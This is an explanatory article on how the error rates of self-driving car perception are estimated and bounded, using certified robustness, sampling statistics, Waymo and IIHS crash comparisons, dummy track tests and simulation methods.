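Ordinary text can cause the same confusion. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited real street scenes and told a model to drive ahead. The model turned right because a roadside advertisement showed the words "turn right" and an arrow. In another scene, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A model that ignored all text would avoid the first error but still make the second.

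*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes a defence that locates the parts of CLIP-type image encoders that respond most to written words and adjusts them without retraining. It made several models much harder to mislead. The defence suits a carton with misleading print on it, but its use in a car is limited because the car still has to read road signs.

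### A proven limit

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter a model's output. It can therefore put an upper limit on the error rate under those changes, which testing with attacks cannot do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) for a method that works with any classifier, however large.

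The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the output. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

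R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the picture shows a child at the kerb and σ is 0.5. The classifier labels about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "pedestrian", which is enough to say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9. The other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, R is 0.64.

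The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most copies must keep their label. In the example, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the share labelled "pedestrian" to 61% at worst. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Nobody can extend the guarantee to larger changes without knowing more about the classifier. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any such change, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would switch to another label.

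A change of 0.64 is tiny compared with ordinary changes in a street scene. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Making the whole picture brighter by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of size √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, more than twice the limit. A shadow that darkens a quarter of the picture by 50 steps is a change of about 38, some 60 times the limit. Larger pictures tolerate more noise, which allows a larger R, but the same shadow also produces a larger change in them.

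When a child crouches or puts on a brown coat, thousands of pixels also change by large amounts. The new picture is far outside the guarantee, although any driver would still recognise a child. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes. Covering poses and costumes would require a mathematical description of every picture that a child at a kerb could produce, which nobody has.

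The method also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the classifier labels the child "other", the method can certify "other". In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label against changes of size 1.0 for 37% of pictures in a standard collection of photographs. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A company could compute certificates in advance for recorded images, but they would apply only to those images and their near-copies, and the car's cameras will capture new ones.

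### When nobody is attacking

Attackers alter almost no objects on residential streets, so the success rate of an attack is a poor estimate of how often a car will miss something. Cao and colleagues compared a traffic cone whose shape they had designed to fool the system with one they had deformed at random by about the same average amount. The camera and lidar networks both missed the randomly deformed cone in 8% of scenes and the designed one in 100%. The attack therefore worked mainly because the shape was chosen to fool the networks, rather than because the cone was deformed.

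Still, 8% is a lot for a cone that the same networks had detected in every one of those scenes when it was undamaged. It shows that objects the software detects reliably can be close in shape to ones it misses, and that some of the missed ones are easy to find. It isn't a miss rate for battered cones on real roads, because a lorry doesn't crush a cone by moving each point on its surface at random. It also comes from single frames, and a car approaching a cone captures many.

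An odd object can also disturb the recognition of things around it. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes how researchers pasted a picture of an elephant into a photograph of a living room. The detector then labelled a chair as a couch and no longer detected a cup. In some trials it missed a row of books that it had detected before, even when the elephant was far from them. The researchers had not optimised the elephant to fool the detector. The experiment used an early detector and an indoor scene, but the street equivalent would be a mattress on the pavement that makes the software miss a child farther along.

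Rare errors matter less when each object that causes one is unique. If one cone in a billion has a shape the software misses, a fleet that passes a million different cones a day will encounter such a cone about once every three years. But manufactured objects come in identical copies. A delivery company that puts the same picture of cyclists on 500 vans repeats one accidental illusion across a city every day. The same is true of a popular Halloween costume or a carton whose printed design happens to resemble something else.

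## Why the error rate is hard to bound

A company might claim that its software misses at most 1 child in 100,000. To justify that limit, it has to define a miss and the population of encounters the limit covers, check a random sample from that population, and choose a confidence level. At 95% confidence, its method must produce a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.

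A miss could mean a wrong label in one frame, a wrong label for a whole encounter, or a correct label that comes too late for the car to stop. For a child at the kerb, a sensible definition of a miss is a failure to recognise her as someone to slow down for by the last moment when braking would avoid hitting her.

The error rate depends just as much on the population of objects being counted. The table shows invented figures for software that misses 0.5% of children and correctly treats every other object as harmless.

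| | Ordinary street | Outside a school |
|---|---|---|
| Objects at the kerb | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Children among them | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Children missed | 5 | 500 |
| Share of "harmless" objects that are children | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,800 |

The braking threshold of about 1 in 100,000 applies to the last row, since the car has to decide whether to brake for an object without knowing what it is. The same software meets the threshold on the ordinary street but misses it by a wide margin outside the school.

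### Rare errors need large samples

If each encounter has a probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out any p so high that this chance would be below 5%. The limit is therefore the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that at most 1 in 100,000 "harmless" objects is a child, testers would have to check about 300,000 such objects and find no child among them. A sample with a few misses can also support this limit, but it has to be larger.

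| Misses found | 95% upper limit | Sample needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 7 | 13.1/n | 1,315,000 |

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same formula to deaths per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them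 before release.

Fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. Waymo's had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance, although it drove most of them after the service opened to the public. Encounters with children are also far more common than deaths. If one in five of Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips passes a child at the kerb, the company gets 300,000 such encounters in three weeks. Reviewers spending a minute on each could check them all in 5,000 hours, which a company of that size could easily afford.

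It is hard to find the right encounters to check. If the company searches its recordings for children with the same software that drives the car, the search will leave out the children the software missed. It needs a second method, such as a slower and more powerful network or people watching randomly chosen video, and that method will miss some children too. If the second method can find a share s of the misses and finds none in n encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/(n × s). At s = 0.5, the limit is twice what it would be if the method could find every miss. If s is unknown, the company can't calculate a limit.

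The miss rate can also be high in rare conditions even when the average is low. Perhaps one child encounter in 10,000 involves a child crouching behind a carton at dusk. To show a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 for those children alone, the company would need 3 billion child encounters, which would take more than 500 years at 100,000 a week.

### Twenty frames are not twenty tests

A camera running at ten frames a second records 20 frames in two seconds. If software misses a child in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses her in all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If it instead misses the same 10% of children in every frame, the miss rate per frame is still 10%, but the chance that it misses a given child in all 20 is 1 in 10.

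A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Let θ be the miss rate per frame for a particular child in particular conditions. The chance of missing a randomly chosen child for m frames is the average of θᵐ over all children, which is at least as high as the mth power of the average θ. Suppose θ is 0.91 for one child in ten, perhaps because she is small, in shadow and half hidden, and 0.01 for the rest. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of missing a child for 20 frames is about 0.1 × 0.91²⁰, or 1.5%, nearly all of it from the hard cases.

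In the Tempe crash, the labels were wrong for more than five seconds, which is close to the worst case. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that such long runs of errors are much rarer than isolated errors. Companies therefore have far less data on the errors that cause crashes than on single-frame errors.

A company can avoid this problem by counting each encounter once and ignoring the frame rate. That is the right approach, but encounters are also related to one another. A fleet may pass the same crossing guard, the same playground and the same badly lit corner hundreds of times. As a rough guide, if a sample consists of groups of m encounters with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is worth only

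n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent encounters. With 100 encounters on each street and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 300,000 is worth about 27,500. A clean result then supports a limit of about 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Every car in a fleet may also run the same software. If one human driver fails to notice a child in a box costume, the next may well notice her, but the next robotaxi may repeat the first one's error. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that computer drivers lack the independence that makes people's reactions vary during a power cut. Even if 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handle a dead traffic light correctly, 20 cars get into trouble at the same time.

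### Kinds of object nobody has met yet

The rule of three covers unfamiliar objects as long as they appear as often in future as they did in the sample. But a company fixes the errors it finds, so it usually also needs to know how much of the risk comes from things it has never encountered.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers part of this. Suppose a fleet has had a million encounters, and reviewers have sorted the objects into kinds. They found 500 kinds exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is

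(kinds seen exactly once) / (encounters) = 500 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 2,000.

To see why, we can pick one of the million encounters at random and imagine that it came last. Its kind would have been new only if no other encounter in the record was of that kind, which is true of 500 of the million. The next real encounter has almost the same chance of being a new kind, provided that the roads have not changed.

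A chance of 1 in 2,000 is 50 times the braking threshold of 1 in 100,000. The software could still stay within that limit if it handled at least 98% of new kinds correctly and made almost no errors on familiar ones. This is possible because a network can respond sensibly to kinds of object that were absent from its training data. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, which is far too little time to meet every hazard. But the company would still need to bound the error rate on new kinds, and it has no sample of objects it has never met. It can hold back some known kinds during training and test on those, but they may be easier than the kinds nobody thought of.

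The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide objects into kinds. If the only kinds are "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "other", nothing is ever new, but if the reviewers record clothing, posture, lighting and everything nearby, almost every encounter is. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a portable one look similar, but a car should drive on after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second. His team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. People and yellow clothing are both common, so a reviewer might not have counted a child in a yellow raincoat as a new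 kind.

### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two invented fleets to show why this matters. Both fleets start with one dangerous surprise per million miles. They drive a billion test miles, and their engineers fix every problem they find. The row on kinds seen once is derived from Koopman's numbers, assuming surprises occur at random.

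| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Almost all | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very high, with luck | 1.01 million |

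The second fleet's engineers fix about 1,000 problems but improve safety by only 1%. A company might wrongly conclude from such a long list of fixes that its cars are nearly ready. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman wrote that a heavy tail could defeat any simple process of driving, failing and fixing.

Koopman's slide had a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and real roads may be closer to the first fleet. A company can check this by counting the kinds of surprise that appear only once in its logs, which the Good-Turing method uses to estimate how often new kinds will appear. For the second fleet, the estimate is about 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's result. For the first, it is close to zero. The number of kinds seen only once is therefore more informative than the number of problems fixed,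 though it still depends on how a kind is defined, which is difficult to settle.

Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is the combination of rarity and complexity, not the shape of the distribution. During training, a network averages, over many examples, the changes to its settings that would reduce its errors. If only one example in a million contains useful information about a hazard, the others contribute mostly noise. Their main result is that, under their assumptions, the variance of that average is then at least a million times what it would be with only the informative examples. They also say that methods for balancing common and rare classes usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1.

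Their claim about shape is right for measuring a total rate, since both of Koopman's fleets would need the same number of miles for the rule of three. It is less convincing for fixing errors, because the two fleets differ only in shape, yet one ends up much safer than the other. Simulation can produce rare events much faster than driving, but *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the probability of failure under a distribution of traffic that the engineers must supply. If they leave out a kind of object, it still contributes nothing to the estimate.

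### Old evidence and new software

A bound on the error rate applies to one version of the software on the roads where the company collected the sample. If a fraction ε of later encounters are of a kind not found on those roads, and nobody knows how the software handles them, the upper limit rises from p to about p + ε. For example, if 1 encounter in 1,000 in a new city is unlike any in the old ones, a limit of 1 error in 100,000 encounters rises to about 1 in 990. This is the worst case, in which the software gets all the new encounters wrong. It will probably handle many of them well, but the company can't tell how many from the old sample.

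Updates also make the error rate harder to bound, because retraining changes a network's settings throughout, and a new version may miss a child that the old one recognised. If a company finds one miss in 300,000 encounters and changes its network to fix it, it has to start counting error-free encounters from zero before it can apply the rule of three to the new version. Even a targeted fix may fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, but describes this as speculation.

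Discarding all earlier evidence after every update seems too strict, because engineers usually have good reasons to expect a new version to be at least as safe as the old one, and they can rerun old recordings to look for new errors. Bayesian statistics can account for these reasons by combining a prior belief about the error rate with new data. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible rate, and when errors are rare, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

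Conservative Bayesian methods, which come from research on software reliability, require only a partial belief. The engineers might say that they are 90% sure the new version's miss rate is at most 1 in a million, and nothing more. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. Let θ now be their confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the limit they want to prove. After n clean encounters, the least favourable prior gives a probability of

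θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

that the true rate is at most b. This prior puts the "good" case at exactly ε, the highest rate the engineers' statement allows, and the "bad" case just above b, where clean encounters are least effective at ruling it out.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean encounters needed to be 95% sure it is at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
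| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

With strong prior evidence, the company needs about a quarter as many clean encounters as under the rule of three, but it needs more if the evidence is weak. The reduction depends on whether the engineers can justify their 90%. If that figure comes from rerunning recordings in which the old software found all the children, the same blind spot affects both the prior and the new data. The formula still assumes independent encounters on unchanged roads.

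Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a related Bayesian risk assessment in which a lack of evidence about a situation counts against the truck. This gives its engineers a reason to investigate situations they know little about. The method is internal, and Kodiak acknowledges that demonstrating a very low rate of severe collisions by brute force would take an infeasible number of tests.

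### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety record is the best reason to doubt that this matters much in practice. Waymo reports that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers, over 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026.

| Crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 |
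| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Injury crashes involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crashes involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and they include crashes where someone else was at fault. Waymo based the human figures on police records and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It counts each vehicle in a crash, because counting a two-car crash once would make human drivers look safer. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

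The table shows the smallest improvement in front-to-rear crashes. These include crashes where another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which needless braking can cause. The table does not show how many involved a false alarm.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, checked part of the record with a different method in *Rise of the machines*, which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than adding unreported human crashes. They kept 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower.

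The agreement is encouraging, although the two human benchmarks are far apart. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies its figure by only about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because the IIHS averaged over a wide urban area and Waymo's cars often drive in busy neighbourhoods. But Waymo's lower injury rate does not depend on using the higher benchmark. Across all five cities, its rate of 0.67 per million miles is 55% below the IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49, even though Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

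Another reservation is that the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS researchers kept, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in pedestrian injuries doesn't depend on passengers either.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is a fair baseline for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, but a parent may reasonably want a robotaxi to be safer than a sober, attentive neighbour. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point.

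The results are less certain for the rarest crashes. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Based on IIHS figures, human drivers would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over the same distance, so a difference of one or two crashes could change the conclusion.

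### A bound on harm

The seven pedestrian crashes are enough to set a meaningful limit on the rate of such crashes. The calculation used in the earlier table of misses gives a 95% upper limit of 13.1 crashes per 271.3 million miles, or one pedestrian injury crash every 21 million miles. The human benchmark is about one every 3 million. The limit assumes that crashes occur independently, that the company reported all of them, and that the mix of streets and software stays the same. If those assumptions hold, the limit is strong evidence that the cars are unusually safe around pedestrians.

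That result took many miles of driving. In the smaller IIHS sample, Waymo's cars had only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian. The estimated rate was 76% below the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 97% below to 69% above.

Converting the bound on injuries into one on recognition errors requires two more numbers. For a missed child to be hurt, she must enter the car's path, and nothing else must prevent the collision. The injury rate is therefore roughly

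(encounters per mile) × (share missed) × (share of missed children who are hit).

If a car passes a child at the kerb every 10 miles, Waymo's distance includes about 27 million such encounters. Even if misses caused every pedestrian crash, the error rate implied by a limit of 13.1 crashes would depend heavily on how often a missed child is hit.

| Share of missed children who are hit | Most misses consistent with the crash record | Limit on the miss rate |
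|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 655 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 65,500 | 1 in 410 |

The limit on the miss rate varies a hundredfold because most children at the kerb stay there and a car may slow down for some other reason, so a miss may not lead to a crash. Some pedestrian crashes also have causes other than recognition errors, including, by Waymo's account, the one in Santa Monica. The crash record also reflects more than the software's performance. Koopman describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of a computer and remote human assistants, who can help when the car requests it.

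There is a strong case that a bound on injuries is enough for the streets and software that produced the record, since a miss that never hurts a child does no harm. The case is weaker for decisions about the future, because a change in traffic or driving policy could turn harmless misses into collisions. A company that measured only crashes would not find out until someone got hurt.

Waymo pools all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, so the overall crash rate could hide a recent release that is worse. The IIHS data show no sign of this. The overall rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, though the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes. To approve a new release, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case (a structured argument that the cars are safe enough to deploy), not on the crash comparison.

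IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no one can calculate crash rates for operators other than Waymo because they don't publish their driverless mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Waymo's comparison covers only five of its 15 cities. None of the five gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about how well the cars recognise a child in a white coat beside a snowbank.

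## How recognition is tested

New software has no crash record when a company decides whether to release it, so engineers test it on recorded data, on tracks and in simulation, and then monitor it on the road. These methods differ in how much of the car they test and how closely the test resembles a real street.

### Scores on recorded data

The cheapest test runs the perception system on recordings in which people have already marked every object. The usual score is average precision. Suppose a set of street images contains four children, and a detector reports "child" five times. Engineers sort the five detections by confidence and work down the list.

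| Confidence | What was there | Share of detections right so far | Children found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Child | 1/1 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | Cardboard box | 1/2 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.80 | Child | 2/3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | Child | 3/4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.30 | Bin | 3/5 | 3 of 4 |

They take the share of correct detections at each row where the detector found a child, add these up, and divide by the number of children:

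(1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.60.

The zero is for the fourth child, whom the detector missed at every confidence level. Many benchmarks smooth the shares first, which would give 0.63 here.

Now suppose a second detector finds all four children but ranks a false alarm just above each of them. Going down its ranking, half of the detections up to and including each child are correct, so its average precision is 0.50. It scores lower than the first detector even though it misses no children. The second detector may well be better for a car that should brake even when the probability of a child is very low.

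Average precision also doesn't measure what the car does with the detections. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that would score well and still make a simulated car break a driving rule, for example by hitting another vehicle. They used the nuScenes detection score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines average precision with errors in position, heading and other properties.

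The researchers began with simulated drives in which the planner received the true position of every vehicle. They deleted one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive. If this caused a crash, they shortened the deletion until it was just long enough to cause one. They then ran a second search that made small random changes, restoring some of the missing detections and slightly shifting positions and headings. They kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

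In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the first search ended with 48 missed detections and 330 correct ones. The second ended with one miss and 389 correct detections, whose positions were off by an average of 6 centimetres and whose headings were off by about 2 degrees. The car still crashed, although the score was 0.98. Most of the errors the researchers found scored above the 99th percentile of what a leading camera-and-lidar detector achieved on real recordings. The errors were harmful because they were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to the other vehicle.

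The study by Sadeghi and colleagues is good evidence that a high score does not guarantee safe driving, but it gives no estimate of how often such errors would occur on a road or how often a high-scoring system would crash. They had tuned their system so that 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collisions in any of the test situations. Slightly altering a harmful sequence of errors usually prevented the crash, so each sequence is an isolated case. But the sequences were quite likely under their statistical model of the detector's errors, and nobody can add up the probability of all the harmful ones. The study also covered only two planners and only errors about cars.

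### Dummies on a test track

A track test measures whether a car stops in time, so an error in any step from detection to braking can lower the result. The best-known public tests come from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and from the IIHS in the United States. Both include a scenario in which a child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles.

| | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
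|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph) | 12 and 25 mph |
| Light | Day and night | Day |
| Runs | A random sample of the carmaker's predicted results | Three at each speed |
| Score | Based on impact speed | Based on average reduction in speed |

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the child dummy's speed at 5 km/h. A companion document, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), places the parked vehicles that hide the dummy 1 metre to the side of the test car. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and would hit the dummy with the middle of its front, the dummy is in view for about 1.4 seconds. A car at 60 km/h covers 23 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.2 seconds to detect the dummy and apply the brakes. A child running at 3 metres per second would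 be in view for less than half as long as the dummy.

The IIHS tests with an adult dummy take place in the dark. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the dummy crosses in front of a car going 12 or 25 mph, or stands near the edge of the lane ahead of a car going 25 or 37 mph. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* explains that there is no night test with a child dummy because few child pedestrians die at night. The omission makes sense for a programme that aims to prevent the most common deaths, but it leaves out the condition in which Li, Chen and colleagues found that research detectors missed 63% of children.

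Euro NCAP asks carmakers to predict the result for every combination of speed and impact point. In each scenario, the laboratory checks three randomly chosen combinations from the basic range and two from a harder range. A few runs can show that a prediction was too optimistic, but they provide little information about rare errors. If a car passes three runs out of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

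The test dummies are standard products that carmakers can buy and practise with. A good result shows that the car recognises this particular dummy when it is upright and its legs are moving, but is weaker evidence that the car would recognise a child who is crouching or wearing a box. Euro NCAP has begun to reward cars that cope with more variety. In some test variations, the adult dummy passes a rubbish bin, a lamp post or two parked bicycles, and in one the child dummy comes out from between two parked vehicles.

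However, the protocol has no track test for changes in a pedestrian's appearance, bad weather or low sun, the conditions in which recognition is hardest. For these, it relies mostly on data that the carmaker collected from real driving. All the added variations together are worth 0.25 of the 2.5 points for the child scenario.

A car could do well in tests with dummies by braking for almost anything. Euro NCAP partly guards against this. If a car going at least 40 km/h cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h, the carmaker must submit evidence that false alarms are rare in ordinary driving. Euro NCAP may check this in situations where the car should not brake, but the protocol sets no maximum false-alarm rate.

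Recent cars generally do well. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* reports that every model in a group of electric vehicles earned one of the top two IIHS ratings, "good" or "acceptable", for avoiding pedestrians. In results published in November 2025 under its previous rules, Euro NCAP gave the Leapmotor B10 84% and the Mercedes-Benz CLE Coupé 87% for protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. These percentages also reflect how badly the front of the car would injure someone it hit, so they are not detection rates.

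Both programmes test automatic emergency braking in cars with a human driver. The braking system is a last resort for when the driver fails to react, and the test keeps the car at a steady speed until the system intervenes. A robotaxi must also do the driver's job, which includes slowing down beside parked cars before anyone appears. Neither programme rates driverless operation, so the public depends on the operators' own track tests, such as one in which a Cruise car recognised a child dummy but still hit it.

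### Two kinds of simulation

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too dangerous or too rare to stage. In one kind of simulation, a graphics program generates the camera images and lidar points that a car would record on an imaginary street, and the real perception system processes them. Vassilev and colleagues used this method to test how well stop signs are recognized in fog. An engineer can also place a simulated child crouching behind a carton at dusk and repeat the scene from a thousand angles.

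A simulated test can give the wrong miss rate because the network may depend on details of skin, cloth or cardboard that the graphics program reproduces badly. Engineers cannot tell from the simulation alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low. They can check by recreating real recorded scenes in the simulation and comparing the network's detections in the two versions, but this works only for the kinds of scene they have recorded.

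The other kind of simulation uses a perception error model, which takes the true list of objects on the simulated street and introduces errors the perception system might make. For example, it may remove the child for half a second, move her 30 centimetres to the left, or change her label to "other". The planner then drives using the altered list. Since the computer doesn't have to generate images or run a large detector, it can simulate far more drives in the same time.

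Engineers build a model of a perception system's errors from the errors it has made in the past. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network on the output of their detector. For each object actually present, the network estimated the chance that the detector would find it and how far off the detected position would be. A good model also has to account for distance, objects that hide one another, and how long errors last.

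The duration of errors can matter more than their average rate. Suppose that in each frame a model has a 0.01 probability of starting to miss a detected child and a 0.1 probability of recovering from a miss. It misses her in 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%, of frames, and each miss lasts ten frames on average, or a full second at ten frames a second. A simpler model that misses her in a random 9% of frames has the same average rate, but its misses last only 1.1 frames on average and hardly ever more than two or three. A planner could pass every test with the simpler model but fail with the first.

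A perception error model contains only the kinds of error that its engineers found in their recordings. If the detector has never encountered a child in a box costume, the model has no data on how the detector would respond. Random sampling can also miss harmful errors that the model can produce. In a study by Sadeghi and colleagues, a targeted search found crashes that 100 random samples per scenario had missed.

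*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann et al., 2025) describes a newer error model that imitates modern detectors more closely and can also search for damaging errors. It produced realistic errors that raised one planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This kind of search can reveal a planner's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the planner will fail, because it deliberately picks the worst errors.

### Oversampling dangerous situations

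Engineers can estimate the rate of a rare failure much faster by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulation, each failure in that situation counts with a weight of

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of simulated encounters.

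Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a child crouching behind a carton at dusk. Engineers put such a child in half of their simulated encounters, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 encounters, the software meets about 5,000 crouching children and misses, say, 50 of them. These misses contribute

50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

to the overall error rate. With crouching children at their natural frequency, the engineers would have needed about 50 million encounters to record 50 such misses, or 5,000 times as many.

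*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), applied this idea to traffic. The researchers used only the safety-critical parts of the driving data to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves when these would be most informative. They then surrounded a real self-driving car on a test track with virtual traffic. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing with ordinary traffic. But the car's sensors could not detect vehicles that existed only in software, so the experiment tested how the car responded to other drivers but did not test recognition.

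In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2023) simulated a camera-based obstacle detector connected to an automatic braking system. They oversampled the detector's errors, using a program that learned which ones were most likely to lead to a failure. This gave accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of simulations.

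All these estimates depend on the assumed frequencies. If crouching children are ten times as common at dusk as the engineers assumed, they contribute 1 error in 100,000 encounters instead of 1 in a million. The simulated runs would look the same, so running more would not reveal the mistake. A perception error model also requires the engineers to assume how often each error occurs, which is close to what they wanted to find out. Oversampling can make other failures harder to find. If half the runs simulate crouching children, only half are left to reveal a problem with yellow raincoats.

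The speed-up is still useful for comparing two versions of the software. If both face the same situations with the same weights, a moderate error in the frequencies often won't change which version ranks higher. Such an error matters much more when a company wants to claim a particular error rate.

### What the standards require

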